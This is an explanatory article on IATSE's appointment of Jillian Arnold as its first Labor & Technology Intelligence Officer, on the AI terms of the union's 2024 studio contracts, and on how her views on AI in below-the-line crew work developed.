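# IATSE's first Labor and Technology Intelligence Officer

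## The union, its crews and its contracts

In October 2026 the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) appointed the video engineer Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer, a post covering artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. The union represents over 170,000 technicians, artisans and craftspeople in the United States and Canada. They work in film and television production, broadcast, trade shows and live events (IATSE, 2026), which include theater and concerts. Some work in the shops that build scenery and supply equipment.

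Most of these jobs are "below the line". The phrase refers to a line in film budgets that separates the pay of writers, directors, producers and leading actors from the other costs of a production. Camera operators, editors, costumers, grips (who rig cameras and lighting gear) and hair stylists are all below it. Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president of the Mozilla Foundation, a public-interest technology nonprofit, used the term in December 2026, when the foundation and the union announced a joint project on AI. He complained in the release (IATSE, 2026) that the technology industry had mostly approached Hollywood's studios and star performers, while the change had to happen among the crew.

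### The International and its locals

Stagehands from eleven cities founded the union in New York in 1893, according to IATSE's *About Us*, and pledged to support one another's efforts for fair wages and conditions. Canadian branches followed in Montreal and Toronto five years later. Each branch, called a local, represents particular crafts, a particular area, or both. Local 695, for example, represents production sound, video and projection workers in Hollywood, and Arnold was its president. According to *Clearing The Fog*, a guide for newcomers from Canada's IATSE Local 849, the union has 366 locals, 40 of them in Canada. More than 34,000 members are Canadian, about a fifth of the total.

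Locals are legally separate organizations that write their own constitutions, elect their own officers, set their own dues and negotiate contracts on wages and work rules. The central body, which members call the International, coordinates the negotiation of nationwide contracts, lobbies governments, trains local leaders and helps organize non-union workers. The General Executive Board, which runs the International, consists of International President Matthew Loeb, a general secretary-treasurer and 13 vice presidents. Two of the vice presidents are Canadian, and one of them, John Lewis, also leads the Canadian Department, according to IATSE Canada's *Who We Are*. The International elects all its officers at a convention every four years.

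Arnold's post is with the International, so it is closer to the large contracts that many locals share than to the hundreds of smaller ones that locals negotiate themselves.

### The two contracts with the studios

In its biggest negotiations, the union bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), a trade association that has represented the major studios since 1982 and now also represents the streaming services. AMPTP lists 58 industry-wide contracts that it negotiates for hundreds of producers, with IATSE and with the unions of writers, directors, actors, musicians and drivers.

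Two of those contracts cover most of the union's film and television crews. The first is the Basic Agreement, which IATSE (2024) called an umbrella contract for roughly 45,000 workers in its 13 West Coast Studio Locals, most of them in Los Angeles. It contains the terms common to all the crafts, such as pensions, health care, safety and now AI. Beneath it, each local has its own agreement on its craft's wage scales, hours and working conditions. The list of employers at the front of IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024* runs over several pages and includes Netflix Studios, Walt Disney Pictures, costume houses, scenery suppliers and companies that exist to make a single show.

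The second contract, the Area Standards Agreement, covers about 25,000 film and television workers in 23 locals across the United States, excluding Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Chicago. A grip on a studio feature therefore works under the Basic Agreement in Los Angeles but under the Area Standards Agreement in Georgia. Both contracts run from August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2027.

Published counts of the workers and locals differ slightly. ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* gave about 50,000 and 20,000 workers for the two contracts in June 2024, for the same total of 70,000. The Basic Agreement's preamble lists fourteen West Coast locals, while the union counts thirteen in its announcements. This is probably because the preamble includes the Animation Guild, Local 839, which negotiates its own contract with the AMPTP.

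### Members whom neither contract covers

If the two contracts cover about 70,000 people, then about 100,000 of the people the union represents work under other contracts. The second figure is approximate because a freelancer can work under several contracts in a year, but it gives a sense of how far the union's AI terms with the studios extend.

On Broadway, stagehands belong to Local One and wardrobe workers to Local 764. Both negotiate with the Broadway League, which represents theater owners and producers. Yee (2026), in *Broadway Stagehands Avoid Strike After Reaching Tentative Agreement With Theater Operators*, reported that Local One reached a deal on November 24, four months after its previous contract expired. The wardrobe workers still had no deal and had voted unanimously two days earlier to authorize a strike. Other stage units are much smaller. Local 919, for example, represents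 the theater technicians at one college arts center, according to Dartmouth's *International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE)*.

Broadcast, concert and trade show crews also have contracts with their own employers. So do the production staff of television commercials, who won a first contract with the commercial producers' association, as IATSE announced in *Thousands of TV Commercial Production Department Workers Win First Union Contract*. Canadian crews are also outside both studio contracts, because the Area Standards Agreement applies only in the United States and the Basic Agreement mainly in Los Angeles.

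Some work for the big studios can fall outside the Basic Agreement. In September 2026, Local 161 secured a separate AMPTP contract for 30 script coordinators and writers' room assistants in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, aiming to bring their pay and conditions into line with those of their counterparts in Los Angeles, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Script Coordinators and Writers' Assistants Win First Coast to Coast Contract* (2026). Soon afterwards, visual effects workers at Apple Studios won their first contract. Their minimum rates will rise each year by the percentage the union negotiates in the Basic Agreement, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract* (2026). Gains in the Basic Agreement can therefore reach workers it does not cover, but only if another contract copies those gains or is tied to the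 agreement.

### How a term enters a contract

Under Article I of IATSE's Basic Agreement, a side that wants new or changed terms must notify the other by May 1, 2027 and set out its proposals in detail in writing. Talks must then begin within 30 days. If they began on the last permitted day, the two sides would have two months to negotiate before the contract expired.

Much of the work comes earlier, when the union decides what to ask for. Locals collect evidence from their members. The editors' local, for instance, has an online form where members report each AI tool they encounter on a job, partly to prepare for negotiations. IATSE also named two firearms experts, Larry Zanoff for the Basic Agreement and Brook Yeaton for the Area Standards Agreement, to work with its negotiating committees on proposals. A new clause in the 2024 Area Standards terms makes the property master, or a licensed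 technician working under the property master, responsible for guns on set. Arnold chaired the union's AI subcommittee during the 2024 talks.

IATSE's *Negotiations Update* from the spring of 2024 lists retirement and health benefits, AI, wages, working conditions and subcontracting as the subjects of a single week of bargaining. Negotiators trade among these, so a union can accept a smaller raise in exchange for stronger contract language on AI, or weaker language on AI in exchange for a larger raise.

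A tentative agreement between negotiators binds nobody until the members ratify it. Negotiators reached a tentative Basic Agreement in late June 2024 and a tentative Area Standards Agreement within days. Members approved both on July 18, with 85.9% in favor of the Basic Agreement and 87.2% in favor of the Area Standards Agreement. In Local 44, which represents property craftspeople, 3,815 of 5,358 eligible members voted and 3,405 approved (IATSE Local 44, 2024).

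Delegates, rather than the popular vote, decide whether a contract is ratified. The majority in each local determines how all of its delegates vote, and larger locals have more delegates, so a contract can pass even if most voting members oppose it. This made no difference in 2024, when every local voted yes. In 2021, TV Technology's *IATSE Members Ratify New Contracts in a Close Vote* reported that 56% of delegates but only 50.3% of individual voters were in favor.

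Ratified terms take effect before the full contract is finished. For the Area Standards Agreement, IATSE (2024) and the AMPTP drew up a memorandum listing the agreed changes to the previous contract and left the formal wording for later. Its terms applied from August 4, 2024, or the first Sunday after notice of ratification, whichever was later. Loeb's signature on the full text of the Basic Agreement is dated November 3, 2025, fifteen months after the new terms took effect.

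After that, a term protects members only as far as the union can enforce it. The union usually does this through a grievance, a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract. Union and company first try to resolve it between themselves. If they fail, the dispute can go to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider hears both sides and decides. Claims under the AI articles of both contracts can go through this process. In practice, someone on the crew has to notice the breach and report it, and a freelancer who depends on the same employer for the next job may hesitate. The editors' local tells members to raise a problem with the employer if they feel comfortable doing so, and otherwise to call the union.

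### How AI became a subject of bargaining

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA both struck against the AMPTP's companies. Both made limits on AI a main demand and won contract terms on it. Those terms were the standard for comparison when IATSE opened its own talks the following year. TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract* reported that a committee of set designers urged a no vote on the 2024 deal because the writers and actors had won more.

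Both of IATSE's studio contracts now have an article on AI with nested definitions. The broadest is of AI, which the parties accept has become a catchall name. They use it to mean the ability of machine-based systems to solve problems or perform tasks by analysis and logic, and to improve as they analyze more data. Machine learning is a subset of AI in which a system develops its own algorithms from statistical patterns in training data. Generative AI is a subset of machine learning that "generates new content", including text, video, audio, three-dimensional models, code and images. A technology that fits the description is covered, whatever its maker calls it.

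The contracts define "traditional AI" separately, as technology programmed to perform specific functions, and give computer-generated imagery, visual effects and sound effects as examples. Studios may keep using it as they have in the past. The distinction between older and generative tools is less clear than the contracts suggest, because software companies keep adding generative features to programs that crews have used for years.

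The word "prompt" appears in the AI articles but not in their list of definitions. The fullest definition from within the union is in *Emerging Technologies*, an advice page from the Motion Picture Editors Guild (Local 700), which represents film and television editors. It defines a prompt as any user input, in any format, meant to "direct, constrain, influence, or initiate" what an AI system produces. This includes images, video, audio, annotations and metadata, as well as typed text.

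Suppose an editor is cutting a scene that is missing a line of dialogue because the actor hasn't recorded it yet. The editor types the line into a voice generator and puts the result in the cut as a placeholder, which the Motion Picture Editors Guild says is a common use of such tools. The voice generator is generative AI, and the typed line is a prompt. If the editor also uploads a recording of the actor to guide how the voice sounds, that recording is a prompt too.

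The broad definition matters because under both contracts an employer may not require an employee to provide prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee. If a sketch, a sound recording or a set of notes can be a prompt, that rule covers a good deal of ordinary crew work. But the definition is the guild's own wording, which the AMPTP has not agreed to in the AI articles, and an arbitrator could interpret "prompt" more narrowly.

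## The new post and the person who holds it

The public learned of Arnold's appointment in October 2026, three months after the union's leaders did. Loeb announced it on July 27 at a meeting of the General Executive Board in Toronto, during a report from the union's AI commission. Arnold gave that date in *Let’s talk… Part 1*, a column for the magazine of her local, IATSE Local 695. *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script*, the UCI School of Social Ecology's account of a panel discussion at the University of California, Irvine, already used her new title on October 8. Manfredi (2026) reported the appointment for TheWrap on October 23 in *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer*, and the union posted its own notice three days later.

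In the IATSE notice, Loeb described Arnold as "a resource and a voice" for members in both countries, on public policy and on workplace problems that come with new tools. John Lewis of the Canadian Department pointed out that a company may use a technology in one country but not the other, and said he expected Arnold's expertise to help members in both countries in bargaining. Arnold said she had seen technology expand what workers can do, and had also seen why they need "a meaningful voice" in how companies develop it and bring it into the workplace.

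An adviser can explain a new tool to a local or a negotiating committee without anyone's permission. But to influence how a software company builds the tool, the union needs the company's cooperation, or a contract or law that compels it.

### What the job involves

Arnold wrote in her column that she would advise Loeb and other leaders on technology and innovation. The job is full-time, so she is giving up her work as a video engineer in live television. In late October The Hollywood Reporter ran an article on her plans, and Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026) reprinted its opening. The article said her plans cover contract negotiations, "reskilling and upskilling" (training members for new jobs or to use new tools in their current ones), and federal and state policy. She also wants crew members to help create AI tools.

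The word "intelligence" in the title fits the information-gathering side of the work. Suppose a studio tests a program that turns a designer's sketch into construction drawings. Somebody at the union has to find out what the program does, whether it counts as generative AI under the contract, which other locals have come across it, and what the union should ask for. A single local may see only how the program affects its own members, while an officer of the International could compare reports from many locals.

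Loeb had already explained why he wants such reports in a letter on AI in the union's first-quarter bulletin (IATSE, 2026). He wrote that AI would probably be the most profound technological change so far. The union had responded to earlier changes by claiming each new method as its jurisdiction, meaning the work that a contract reserves for its members. When employers objected, it had largely won through bargaining, grievances and arbitration. Loeb asked members to tell the union whenever they see or hear that AI will do a task belonging to their department, and to "claim it and do the job" if they can do the work with the new tool.

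This approach depends on hearing about a tool before a studio gets used to giving the work to someone else. Even with better information, a successful claim decides only who operates the tool, and the employer may need fewer operators than it needed craftspeople before.

### An adviser among elected officers

The union describes Arnold's role more modestly than The Hollywood Reporter did in its headline, which used the term "tech czar" and so suggested someone who gives orders. She was appointed to the post and has no seat on the elected General Executive Board. She presumably answers to Loeb now, whereas as president of Local 695 she answered to members who could vote her out.

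Her role also differs from a negotiator's. An adviser helps write the proposals and works out what the other side's wording would allow, but does not make the trades or reach the tentative agreement. Arnold's experience chairing the AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks with the studios is closer to the adviser's role. She wrote in the fall of 2026 that she would spend the rest of the year preparing for the next round, but neither her column nor the union's notice mentions a formal position for her on the 2027 negotiating committee.

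The union already had a senior officer for AI, Vanessa Holtgrewe. Arnold called her "Vice President and AI Chair" in IATSE Local 695's *Let's talk about … AI and Washington, D.C*, from the winter of 2026. Holtgrewe is the union's twelfth vice president, so, unlike Arnold, she votes on the board's decisions. She and Arnold, together with Loeb and the union's political director, Tyler McIntosh, commented on a set of AI principles that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, published in October 2025. Their comments focused on copyright, particularly the use of creative work to train AI without consent or payment.

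The notice of Arnold's appointment does not mention Holtgrewe or explain how the two divide the work on AI. Holtgrewe may continue to oversee AI policy as an elected officer while Arnold does the daily research and advising. But Arnold has taken over some of the public speaking. When the union and the Mozilla Foundation announced their joint project in December, Arnold was the only union representative IATSE quoted.

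Neither the notice nor Arnold's column gives a budget or salary for the post. Delegates to the International's 2025 convention raised the quarterly payment that most locals make for each member by $3 in each of four years, starting in January 2026. With 170,000 members, the increase would bring in at most about $2 million extra in the first year, but neither the notice nor the column connects this money with the post.

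Neither mentions any staff working under Arnold. The Hollywood Reporter wrote of "a dedicated staffer", which suggests that the post is one person for now. Neither gives the formal reporting line, though someone advising the president probably reports to the president.

The start date is uncertain. Arnold wrote in the fall issue of her local's magazine as if she had not yet started the job, but she appeared under the new title in early October. By the end of that month, The Hollywood Reporter was calling her Local 695's former president. There is no stated term length and no mention of a vote by the board or the convention to create the post.

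Loeb, Lewis and Arnold spoke of advising, helping and representing. None of them described a power to make decisions, such as approving or rejecting a tool, settling a grievance or signing an agreement. Arnold's influence will therefore depend on whether elected officers and negotiators take her advice.

At the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, by contrast, the national executive director and chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also leads the technology and innovation team, according to the World Economic Forum's *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*. He led the union through its 2023 talks and 118-day strike. He also reports to the board on AI, as the title of SAG-AFTRA's *National Executive Director & Chief Negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Presents A.I. Report* shows.

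Under that arrangement, the person who follows the technology can also decide what to trade for a stronger AI clause. But a chief negotiator has many other subjects to handle, whereas Arnold can work on technology all day. IATSE may need a specialist more, since it has to follow how AI affects dozens of crafts, while actors' concerns about AI center more on copies of their own faces, voices and performances.

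### The union's earlier work on AI

Loeb made his announcement on the occasion of a commission's report. He had launched the commission on May 11, 2023, nine days after the writers' strike began, according to the trade site Below the Line (2023). Its members were to come from across the union's crafts, with outside experts from universities and technology companies. TheWrap reported that they would study how AI might change entertainment jobs, and how contracts, laws and training could help share productivity gains fairly.

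Loeb sounded fairly relaxed at the launch. In IATSE's announcement, he compared AI with the arrival of sound and color in film, and presented the commission as part of a commitment to embracing new technologies. IATSE (2023) sounded more worried in the core principles it released on July 5, less than two months later. It warned that AI and machine learning threatened "to fundamentally alter employers' business models and disrupt IATSE members' livelihoods".

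IATSE Local 695 explained the eight principles to its members in its magazine. The first commits the union to working on AI through research, collaboration, education, political and legislative advocacy, organizing and collective bargaining. The second calls for the union to research how members and employers use AI tools now, what the tools can and cannot do, and what later ones may be able to do. This research is close to the job description for Arnold's post, which was created three years later.

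Until 2026 the union spread this work among people with other duties. Holtgrewe presented its case in Washington, and told the US Senate in a written statement that the union represents at least 80 kinds of craft, which made it hard to describe everything AI might do to its members. In early 2024 the union asked the Block Center at Carnegie Mellon University to assemble faculty from several disciplines to analyze AI's effects on industry jobs and recommend policies. The AI subcommittee under Arnold then brought the subject into the 2024 contract talks.

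A full-time post could give this work some continuity. A subcommittee is busiest during negotiations, and outside researchers move on when their project ends, but software companies release new tools throughout a three-year contract. The commission was still reporting to the board in July 2026, so Arnold's post seems to add to the older arrangements rather than replace them.

### From spacecraft tests to live television

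Arnold grew up in Chicago and first planned to be a journalist. In high school she edited the student newspaper and helped in the photo department of the Chicago Tribune, she recalled in IATSE Local 695's *Let’s Meet the Press*. She then trained as a cinematographer at Chapman University in California. She was teaching cinematography there by the time Brown (2012) interviewed her in *TV Is Good 4U* about filming for NASA.

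That work began about a year after she finished her graduate degree, when someone called from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA center in Pasadena that runs many of the agency's robotic missions. Arnold thought the call was a prank. On May 25, 2008, she filmed mission control as the Phoenix lander descended to Mars. In IATSE Local 695's *Let's chat about GPT*, she wrote that she had since worked on more than a dozen of the laboratory's high-profile missions.

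Part of her job was to film tests for engineers to study. For the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, she set up high-speed cameras in a wind tunnel to record its parachute opening. One camera needed an operator, so she spent over an hour in a harness sixty feet up the wall. For the Orion spacecraft, she filmed from a small barge while a crane dropped the capsule into a near-frozen artificial lake ten times. The waves knocked her off her feet. She has since used both stories to explain how she thinks people should approach AI.

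In television she worked as a recordist, the engineer who records the pictures from the cameras and manages the files. According to StudioDaily, her credits include *Grease Live*, *Hairspray* and the MTV Video Music Awards, and she founded Mission Critical Media to advise on digital recording and train video engineers. She joined Local 695 in 2012. Arnold told the local in an interview that she likes to call herself "The Artist Formerly Known as the Tape Operator". She learned to use tape decks as a child, and her craft later moved from tape to servers and then partly to the cloud.

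This history probably helps explain why she treats new technology as something a craft can absorb. But it is one favorable case, because live television still needed someone to record the show after the tape decks had gone. A tool that does the recordist's whole job would be a different kind of change.

According to the union, Arnold was elected president of Local 695 in 2020, becoming the first woman and the first video engineer to win the office in the local's 90 years. An AFL-CIO profile (2024) dates the election to 2021. Members re-elected her in 2023, and that fall the International made her chair of the AI subcommittee for the coming talks.

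Her subcommittee work brought her before other audiences. In *AI in Hollywood* (Arnold, 2024), she spoke about how below-the-line crafts were dealing with AI. The talk was part of a workshop for researchers and creative professionals at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the audience could include people who build AI systems. She recorded the podcast *Jillian Arnold, IATSE 695* (2025) shortly before giving the keynote at an AI training day for Local 891, which represents film crews in British Columbia.

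The union's notice of October 2026 gives her the task of bridging the gap between technology's growing role at work and the union's commitment to productions made "for humans, by humans". This partly repeats how she was already presenting herself, since a Mission Critical Media biography from the time of the 2024 talks used much the same language about her. Loeb may well have designed the post with her in mind.

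### How her views on AI developed

Arnold's columns as president of Local 695 are the fullest record of her thinking. She wrote them partly to reassure members and partly to draw members into union work, so the columns contain more encouragement than analysis.

Arnold's first column on AI, *Let's chat about GPT*, came out in spring 2024, as the contract talks were getting under way. She wrote that she had worked with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, in 2021 and had seen early forms of ChatGPT, which the company released in late 2022. That experience led her to study AI for several years. She concluded that AI was inevitable and that fear, though natural, should lead to problem-solving. "We do not have to fear this change," she told members. She wrote little about what would happen to people whose work an AI tool took over.

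By that summer she was questioning the industry's claims. OpenAI had presented Sora, a program that makes video from written descriptions, and the producer Tyler Perry had halted an $800 million studio expansion because of it. In *Let's Meet the Press*, Arnold pointed out that Perry was calling for limits on AI while using it on his own productions to save hours in the makeup chair. She also looked into *Air Head*, a short film meant to demonstrate Sora, whose makers had needed ordinary filmmaking and visual effects work to finish it because the program kept making errors. She argued that people who had already embraced AI were shaping the story about it.

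Her advice to check who is behind a claim still holds. But the errors in *Air Head* came from an early version of one program, so they are poor evidence about the tools crews encounter in 2026.

After the 2024 contracts took effect, Arnold turned to gathering information. In IATSE Local 695's *Let’s talk about what’s trending*, she proposed a task force to replace a committee that had followed new technology for the local since 2008. The old committee's one clear success was a project to help members get federal licenses when new wireless devices threatened to interfere with the radio frequencies that microphones use. Arnold wanted the new group to ask which AI tools members already used, which crafts they might affect, what the economic gains and losses would be, and what members wished to learn. The answers would guide her in discussions with the studios, including talks on retraining that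 had begun in November 2024. In her new post, she does much the same work for the whole union.

In 2025 she began asking for a larger role for workers. After a dinner with the Mozilla Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, a research organization, she wrote in IATSE Local 695's *Let's talk about Tomorrowland* that workers should "co-create" the future of technology. That fall, meetings with policymakers and educators shifted her attention from Hollywood to the whole American workforce.

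Her summer 2026 column for IATSE Local 695, *Let's talk about breaking tech*, returned to the Orion tests. She explained that engineers push a design until it breaks because they can't fully control something without knowing its limits. She had just helped at an AI workshop in Baltimore, held with the American Federation of Teachers, where participants learned to speed up time-consuming tasks. One man told her that finding the point where the model failed had made him less afraid that AI would take over his life.

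The exercise is a good way to learn what a tool can be trusted with today. But AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a spacecraft's design stays fixed once it has passed its tests. A worker might take comfort when a model fails at a task in April, but its successor may do the same task easily by the fall. The union therefore needs to repeat the tests with each new version before relying on the results in bargaining.

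By the fall of 2026 Arnold was basing her case on the dignity of work. She devoted most of *Let's talk… Part 1* to *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on AI by Pope Leo XIV, and agreed with him that work expresses who people are as well as earning them a living. On this view, a crew member can lose something even if a new job pays just as well. She remains open to the tools, and said at the Irvine panel that crews "aren't opposed to new tools" but would not let anyone use technology to erase their crafts.

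None of these columns contains proposed contract wording for 2027. In the latest, Arnold asked members to come to meetings and tell her what they were seeing on set, what worried them about the tools and what protections would work in practice.

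## What the 2024 contracts allow and forbid

When people at the union call AI a tool, they mean that a worker operates it, judges the result and answers for it, as a camera operator does with a camera. They also mean that AI should complement members' work and "should not lead to job losses", as IATSE wrote in its *AI Core Principles* (2023). Duke University's *AI & the Film Industry* described the union as embracing AI on condition that members keep their jobs. Arnold put the idea forward in Variety in April 2024, during the contract talks.

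The 2024 contracts settle many practical questions about AI by treating it as equipment, for which the film business already has customs. The employer chooses the equipment, pays for it and takes the legal risk of telling someone to use it, and the person operating it earns the union wage. The condition about jobs was harder to turn into a rule, since employers don't usually promise to keep a crew the same size after buying better equipment.

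IATSE's two studio contracts cover AI in nearly identical articles, Article L of the Basic Agreement and item 21 of the memorandum for the Area Standards Agreement. Most of their rules concern an "AI System", meaning any machine-based system with AI as a core function. A program with one minor AI feature may therefore fall outside those rules until an update makes the feature central.

### The employer's choice of tools

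A producer keeps the right to use new technologies in making films and shows, including for "creative elements". It may require employees to use any AI system in their work, or to work from material that a system has produced. For example, a studio could give a set designer an AI-generated picture of a castle and ask for construction drawings, and the designer would have no right under the AI article to refuse.

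The producer can require employees to ask permission before they use AI, and it can reject a tool or its output, for instance because the studio might not be able to copyright the result. Employees must follow the producer's policies on matters such as privacy, security and ethics. The producer must give them those policies and send any written ones to the International. Arnold could use these documents to compare what each studio expects of its crews.

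If a producer tells an employee to use AI for a creative or administrative task, the employee can ask for a consultation about that decision. The producer has to agree to consult only if the production schedule allows time, and the producer still makes the final decision.

How much a consultation must involve is open to interpretation. When the Directors Guild of America accepted similar wording a year earlier, Ivy Kagan Bierman, who leads the entertainment labor practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, said people in the industry expect "meaningful consultation, not just a notice" (Loeb & Loeb, *Two Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried*, 2023). If an arbitrator agreed, a producer who answered a crew member's request with a one-line email could face a claim.

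Directors have a stronger right to consultation, however. Their contract forbids studios to use generative AI for creative elements without consulting the directors it covers, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article from a Harvard law journal. The studio therefore has to start the consultation, whereas an IATSE member has to know about the right and ask for it, possibly two days before a cut is due.

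### Pay, legal risk and scanning

Employees stay covered by the union contract when a producer assigns them to use an AI system, whether they type prompts or supervise the system in some other way. Without this clause, a studio might call prompting a new kind of work outside any union craft and pay less for it. Union insiders told TheWrap that they had visual effects in mind. Studios built up a large non-union workforce when effects moved to computers, and those workers have only recently begun to unionize.

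The clause leaves open which employee gets the work. According to one of the insiders, the union reads "employee" to mean a member of the local whose craft includes the task. Under that reading, only a member of the Art Directors Guild (Local 800) could use an AI system for concept design. The union bases its reading on exchanges with the AMPTP during the talks, which both sides put on the record. Phil Saunders, a concept designer who worked on Iron Man's suits for Marvel, was unconvinced and told TheWrap that "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist". That overstates the problem, because arbitrators do look at bargaining history when a term is unclear, but explicit wording in the contract would have been safer.

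If a producer agrees to use an employee's own AI system, the two must negotiate reasonable reimbursement. Variety's *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* compared this with the "kit rental fee" that crew members charge for their own sound equipment. That comparison makes the reimbursement sound more definite than it is, because the contracts set no rate and the employee can claim nothing unless the producer agrees to use the tool.

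The producer also takes on much of the legal risk. Suppose an illustrator uses a studio's image generator to design a creature, and another company sues because the creature looks like one of its own. The producer must provide the illustrator's legal defense and pay the necessary costs, provided the illustrator used the system within the scope of the job. The protection does not apply if the illustrator

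- caused the harm, even in part, through gross negligence or willful misconduct;
- broke a policy that the producer had disclosed; or
- failed to tell the producer about the use of AI.

The illustrator must also report the claim immediately and cooperate in the defense. A producer with errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement, must add the illustrator to the policy. An illustrator who uses a chatbot without telling the producer could lose all of this protection.

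Scanning is the only use of AI that an employee can veto. A producer needs a crew member's clear consent to scan their appearance or voice for use in a film, for example to add them to a digital crowd. The employee must sign or initial this consent separately from the rest of the employment contract. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and can't make consent a condition of the job. The union must receive a copy of the consent before employees do.

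The veto protects a person's likeness but not the person's work. In their memo urging a no vote, members of the Art Directors Guild's Set Designers Council objected that actors had kept control of their own images while designers had won nothing for the way they design, build models and illustrate. The AI articles contain no rule on whether a studio may train an AI system on members' drawings, edits or recordings.

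### The rule on prompts

The main protection for jobs is a sentence that bars employers from requiring employees to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". To win a claim, the union would have to prove that the employer required the prompts, that the employee supplied them while doing work under the contract, and that a covered employee was displaced as a result. The rule doesn't apply when an employee volunteers the prompts or a producer types them.

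Displacement is the hardest part to prove, and the articles don't define it. A worker who loses a job has clearly been displaced, and one who keeps the job but loses half the tasks may have been. The case is weaker still for someone the studio would have hired a year ago but no longer calls.

The union's summary was a little broader than the final wording. *Hollywood workers union reaches pay, AI use deal with top studios* (Cyprus Mail, June 2024) quoted the union as saying that no employee would have to provide prompts in any manner that "would result in" displacement, while the contracts use "results in". The difference could matter if an employee objects in advance, because the studio can answer that nobody has been displaced yet.

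### Two requests to an assistant editor

Suppose an assistant editor is working on a streaming drama in Los Angeles under the Basic Agreement. A scene is missing six lines of dialogue, and the producer tells the assistant to generate them with a voice tool so the director can watch a complete cut.

The contracts allow this request. The producer may choose the tool and require the assistant to use it, and the assistant remains on the union rate. The assistant can ask for a consultation, but it will probably be brief if the screening is that afternoon. If the assistant would otherwise have recorded the lines, the tool has displaced nobody. IATSE contracts do not cover an actor who might have recorded them, so any objection on the actor's behalf would come from SAG-AFTRA under its own terms.

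The answer could change if the producer had booked a sound crew to record the lines and then canceled, because the prompts might then have displaced the crew. If the tool imitates the assistant's own voice, the producer needs the assistant's consent to the scan, although a studio might argue that a placeholder is not "for use in a motion picture".

A week later, an artist from the Art Directors Guild is drawing storyboards, the sketches that show how a director plans to film a scene. The producer tells the assistant to generate the rest from the script and lets the artist go.

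The contracts bar this request because the producer required an employee to supply prompts and a covered employee lost the job as a result. The artist has a good claim even if the assistant helped willingly. Under the union's reading of "employee", the assignment was also improper before anyone lost work, because storyboards belong to the artist's local, not the editors'.

But the case is unclear if the production never hired a storyboard artist and asked the assistant to generate the boards from the start. The union could say that the tool took an artist's work, and point to earlier seasons when the studio employed one. The studio could reply that "any covered employee" must mean someone it employed, and that no one can lose a job that never existed. On the wording alone, the studio's answer is slightly better. The union's stronger argument would be about jurisdiction, because it wouldn't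 have to prove that the tool displaced a particular artist.

If the producer generates the boards alone at home, the rule on prompts doesn't apply. Saunders expected studios to work this way and told TheWrap that a producer could in effect design a film before it reached an art department.

In any of these cases, the assistant would be wise to call the local before starting, or at least report the tool on the guild's online form. Refusing the work without involving the union would be risky, because the AI article gives employees a right to ask about an assignment but no explicit right to refuse it.

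### Sending the work to another company

Georgia Entertainment's reprint of the Variety article (2024) lists another protection among the details the union released, which is that employers can't outsource the use of AI to non-union labor. The AI articles contain no explicit ban on this. The closest clause keeps employees under the contract while they use AI, which is little help if the people using it work for someone else. The articles also don't change what each contract covers.

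The protection must therefore come mainly from the contracts' general subcontracting terms, in Article XX of the Basic Agreement and item 27 of the Area Standards memorandum. IATSE Local 728 (2025), which represents lighting technicians, told its members that producers may subcontract but keep their obligations under the Basic Agreement. A studio that sends its storyboards to an outside AI company would have to deal with those obligations. These terms would be harder to apply if the studio bought a finished package of designs from a company that had never employed an illustrator.

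### Severance and retraining after technological change

Many of the West Coast locals' own agreements have a clause on "technological change" that is much older than generative AI. Versions of its retraining section, collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Retraining Clause in Contracts*, refer to memorandums that the studios and unions signed in 1965 and 1969. One version numbers severance pay as Article 33 and technological change as Article 43, as does AMPTP's *Videotape Electronics Supplemental Basic Agreement of 2024* (2024), a companion to the Basic Agreement, so the old wording is probably still in use.

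The retraining section applies when a technological change "permanently displaces" someone from a job classification at a producer. The person must have at least one "qualified year" with that producer under the severance rules and be suitable for retraining for an available job. That job can be one the new technology creates, another job within the union's jurisdiction, or a different job with the producer.

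If these conditions are met, the producer must "endeavor to retrain" the worker at its own expense. The worker can decline, but this ends the obligation unless the new job pays less than the old one. The new job can be in another union's craft, but that union first has 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, to supply someone from its own roster. An illustrator who lost work to an image generator could train for an editing job only if the editors' local had nobody available to fill it.

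In 2024 the parties added a sideletter, a separate signed letter that forms part of the deal, confirming that this clause can apply when a studio introduces an AI system. The sideletter also extends the protection to West Coast locals that had no such clause, but only for changes resulting from AI. The costume designers seem to be among these locals, since the contents of Costume Designers Guild's *Agreement of August 1, 2021* (2024) list severance pay but nothing on technological change. The animation workers' contract, published by The Animation Guild (2026), links the clause to AI in its AI article instead of a sideletter.

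The benefit may be small for many crew members. The clause suits someone who works for one studio year after year, but a freelancer who spends four months with each of three producers may never build up a qualified year with any of them. The word "permanently" is another obstacle, because freelancers expect gaps between jobs and can't easily show that a particular gap is permanent.

The old clause may also affect how arbitrators read the rule on prompts. A studio could argue that displacement has the same meaning in both places, so a worker must have permanently lost a position. The union could answer that the negotiators knew the old wording and left "permanently" out of the new rule. The union's argument seems better to me, since the old clause compensates people after a loss, while the new rule forbids an employer to cause that loss in a particular way.

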